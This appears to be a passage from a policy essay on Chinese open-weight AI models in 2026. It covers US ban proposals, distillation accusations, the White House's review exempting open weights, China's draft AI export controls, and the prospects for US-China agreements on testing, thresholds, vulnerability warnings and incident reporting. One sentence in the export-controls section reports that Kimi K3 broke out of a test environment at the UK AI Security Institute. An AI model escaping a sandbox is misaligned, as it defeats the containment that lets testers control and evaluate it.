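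Four days after the launch, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving plans to ban advanced Chinese models. Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* relays Axios's account that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, under its powers to protect supply chains, but officials who feared the rules would hurt innovation blocked them. The Week's *China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future* mentions a milder idea from the same year, an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

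On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, criticised Chinese companies for distilling American models. White House officials said that Moonshot had copied the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model this way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Kratsios also suggested that Moonshot had got round American export limits on Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department was investigating the chips, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and had already accused all three of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

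If the accusation is true, it weakens the case for relying on closed developers' restraint. A company can keep its weights private and still pass on some of its model's ability through the answers it sells. A rival that collects enough of these answers can train its own model on them and publish the weights. Closed developers would then have to guard their weights and also watch for customers who harvest answers.

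American startups and larger technology companies responded to talk of a ban with the two letters described earlier. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House and still advises the president, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

A US ban on foreign open-weight models could protect American companies from hidden faults in those models or from depending on a foreign supplier. It would do little against misuse, because people everywhere else could still download the weights. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) makes this point and adds that a ban could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

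### Washington's decision not to test open models

In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. On 4 August White House officials told AI companies how it would work. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), developers would submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and the government could have access to them during the 30 days before release.

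The programme would exempt open-weight models, though news reports described the exemption differently. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasised Chinese models, while Xinhua wrote about American ones. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* described an exemption for open models in general and gave Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples. These accounts are compatible if the exemption covers both countries' models. Xinhua, citing people familiar with the plan, added that open models might still face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

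The exemption keeps out of the review the models that nobody can withdraw once they are released. It is partly practical, since Moonshot would have little reason to volunteer for an American review, and the government can test a Chinese model once its weights are public. But testing after publication can't prevent a mistaken release. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the light approach on the day of the meeting, saying that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump the same day asking for a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They feared that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American systems would make Chinese alternatives look easier to use.

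The government has gone further with its own computers. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, citing data security and supply-chain risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The order leaves private companies free to run DeepSeek's models, and Microsoft had already offered one of them to its cloud customers.

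### What China gains from open models

Open weights have given Chinese companies customers and influence that American export controls made harder to get in other ways. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that companies have been able to send open models abroad without an export licence. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, received government money and turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model is based on Alibaba's Qwen. On 16 July, the day Kimi K3 was released, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there and help spread Chinese AI.

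The next day China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source. He also called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites these remarks in disagreeing with Homeland Security News Wire, which calls Xi's encouragement unconditional. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, including in the country's rules on generative AI, and insist on both even where the two conflict. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

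His reading fits what officials were doing in private. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that by early July the government had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to China's best models and about harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. China doesn't want rivals to have its best technology, so it has a motive for limits that is unrelated to protecting foreigners from misuse.

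### The draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), required exporters to start registering such exports at once.

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of the largest models, including their weights. A model would need to meet only one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examined which models would meet them and where each test is weak:

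| Test in the draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use only part of their weights at a time |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 | A developer can build a slightly smaller model |
| A place in the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | Rankings disagree, and the draft names none |

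The draft's exceptions would keep it from seriously limiting open models. It excludes technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights can circulate freely. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies making AI technology open source would get automatic licences, which are issued more or less on application. Selling foreigners access to a hosted model wouldn't count as exporting the model.

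The rules on hacking are stricter. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to write and disguise malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence. It isn't clear how these rules would apply to a general-purpose model that can also do these things. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes the scope of the controls as unsettled. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the controls as a proposal.

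A proposal can make developers more or less cautious before it becomes law. ChinaTalk observes that a developer has reason to publish a very large model quickly, while published weights are still exempt. But Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, found signs of caution in November. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

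Some of this might have happened anyway. Alibaba sells access to its models and may simply want more customers to pay. The companies also had recent reasons to worry about hacking. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. The reductions in hacking skills may not last, since fine-tuning can restore much of what a developer suppresses.

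The columnist Catherine Thorbecke doesn't expect the flow of Chinese open models to stop soon, but she argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could stop them. This partly helps the prospects for an agreement. China is building the legal means, including licences, to hold back a dangerous release, and its own hospitals and power stations are also exposed to whatever its companies publish. But a government can use the same licences to put pressure on countries that depend on its models, which would make foreign governments suspicious of any limit it proposed.

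### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. On 10 November Bessent said he expected their next meeting, in Shenzhen later that month, to include an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

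Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, but Bessent's reported remarks didn't mention open weights. Exchanging practices also doesn't commit either country to using them. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They would still have to agree on a shared rule.

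### What an agreement could cover

Governments and companies could agree on common tests, shared thresholds, warnings to defenders or joint reporting of incidents. Some of these depend much more than others on everyone taking part.

| Agreement | Would it help if some developers stayed out? | Could others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Yes, for the models tested | Yes, once the weights are public |
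| Shared thresholds for release | Little, if an outsider has an equally capable model | Yes, but too late to undo a breach |
| Warnings to defenders | Yes, until an outsider publishes without warning | Partly |
| Incident reports | Yes | Hardly at all |

Shared tests are the easiest to start with, and open weights make them easier to check. Anyone who downloads the weights can repeat a test without the developer's permission. If testers record a hash of the file when they examine a model before release, anyone can later confirm that the developer published the same file. Customers of a hosted model can't tell whether its owner has changed it since the test.

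Two countries could agree on the tests without every other country joining, and both would learn from each result. But they may be reluctant to share the most useful tests, because a good test of hacking or biology reveals what its designers know about attacks. They also need people to run the tests. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) reports that the main American testing agency has a yearly budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no single specialised agency, and several ministries and regulators share the work.

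Shared thresholds would define which results should stop a release. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and they cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared thresholds urgent. China's draft and California's SB 53 both use 10²⁶ operations, but for different purposes. The largest Chinese models fall below that figure but above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

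Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, but outsiders have to estimate the computing used in training or trust the developer's figure. Neither number measures danger. A small model that specialises in hacking might fall below both limits, while a very large one that writes good poetry might exceed them. Ranking models against one another is no better as a safety limit, because next year's eleventh-best model may be more dangerous than this year's best. A useful threshold would have to be based on the results of shared tests.

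Release follows the weakest-effort rule, so a threshold works only if nearly every capable developer respects it. This is easier to achieve because few companies can train such models and most of them are in the United States or China. An agreement between the two governments would cover most of the field, though France's Mistral and others would have to join as they caught up. China could enforce its side through export licences, if it removed the automatic approval for dangerous models. The United States would need new rules to promise the same, since its review is voluntary and leaves out open weights.

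A breach of a limit on publishing weights would be obvious because publication is public, whereas arms inspectors usually have to find what a country has hidden. But by the time anyone noticed, the weights would be on thousands of computers, so the threat of a penalty would have to deter publication. A government could also claim that thieves had leaked the model, and others might struggle to prove otherwise.

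**Warnings to defenders** require the least trust between rivals. A developer that gives software makers a month to fix flaws before it releases a model protects the users of that software, even if no other developer does the same. Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses before it published GLM-5.3, without any treaty. The benefit ends if another developer publishes a similar model during that month.

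The recipients can say whether a warning arrived, but they can't be sure it was complete. A government that learns about an unrepaired flaw in foreign software could use it for spying, so an agreement should require warnings to go directly to the people who can fix the software. Developers could let foreign security teams use a hosted version of the model during the notice period. Under China's draft, a company could probably offer such access to a restricted model without an export licence, because the weights would stay in China.

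**Incident reports** are the only one of the four that the American and Chinese governments have clearly agreed to exchange. Even a partial exchange would be useful, because each government would learn something from every true report it received. But missing reports are hard to detect. Lee and Hedlin point out that the governments may also have little to send. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Lee and Hedlin think binding, verifiable agreements will take both countries a long time.

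Open weights widen the gap because even an honest developer doesn't know what people do with its model. Reports would have to come from victims, security companies and hosting platforms, as CrowdStrike's did. These reports would be especially valuable when an attack looks like the work of a government. Anyone can run a DeepSeek model, so finding that one was used in an attack on an American power company would reveal very little about who ordered it. A direct channel would let Chinese officials share what they knew before the US government decided how to respond.
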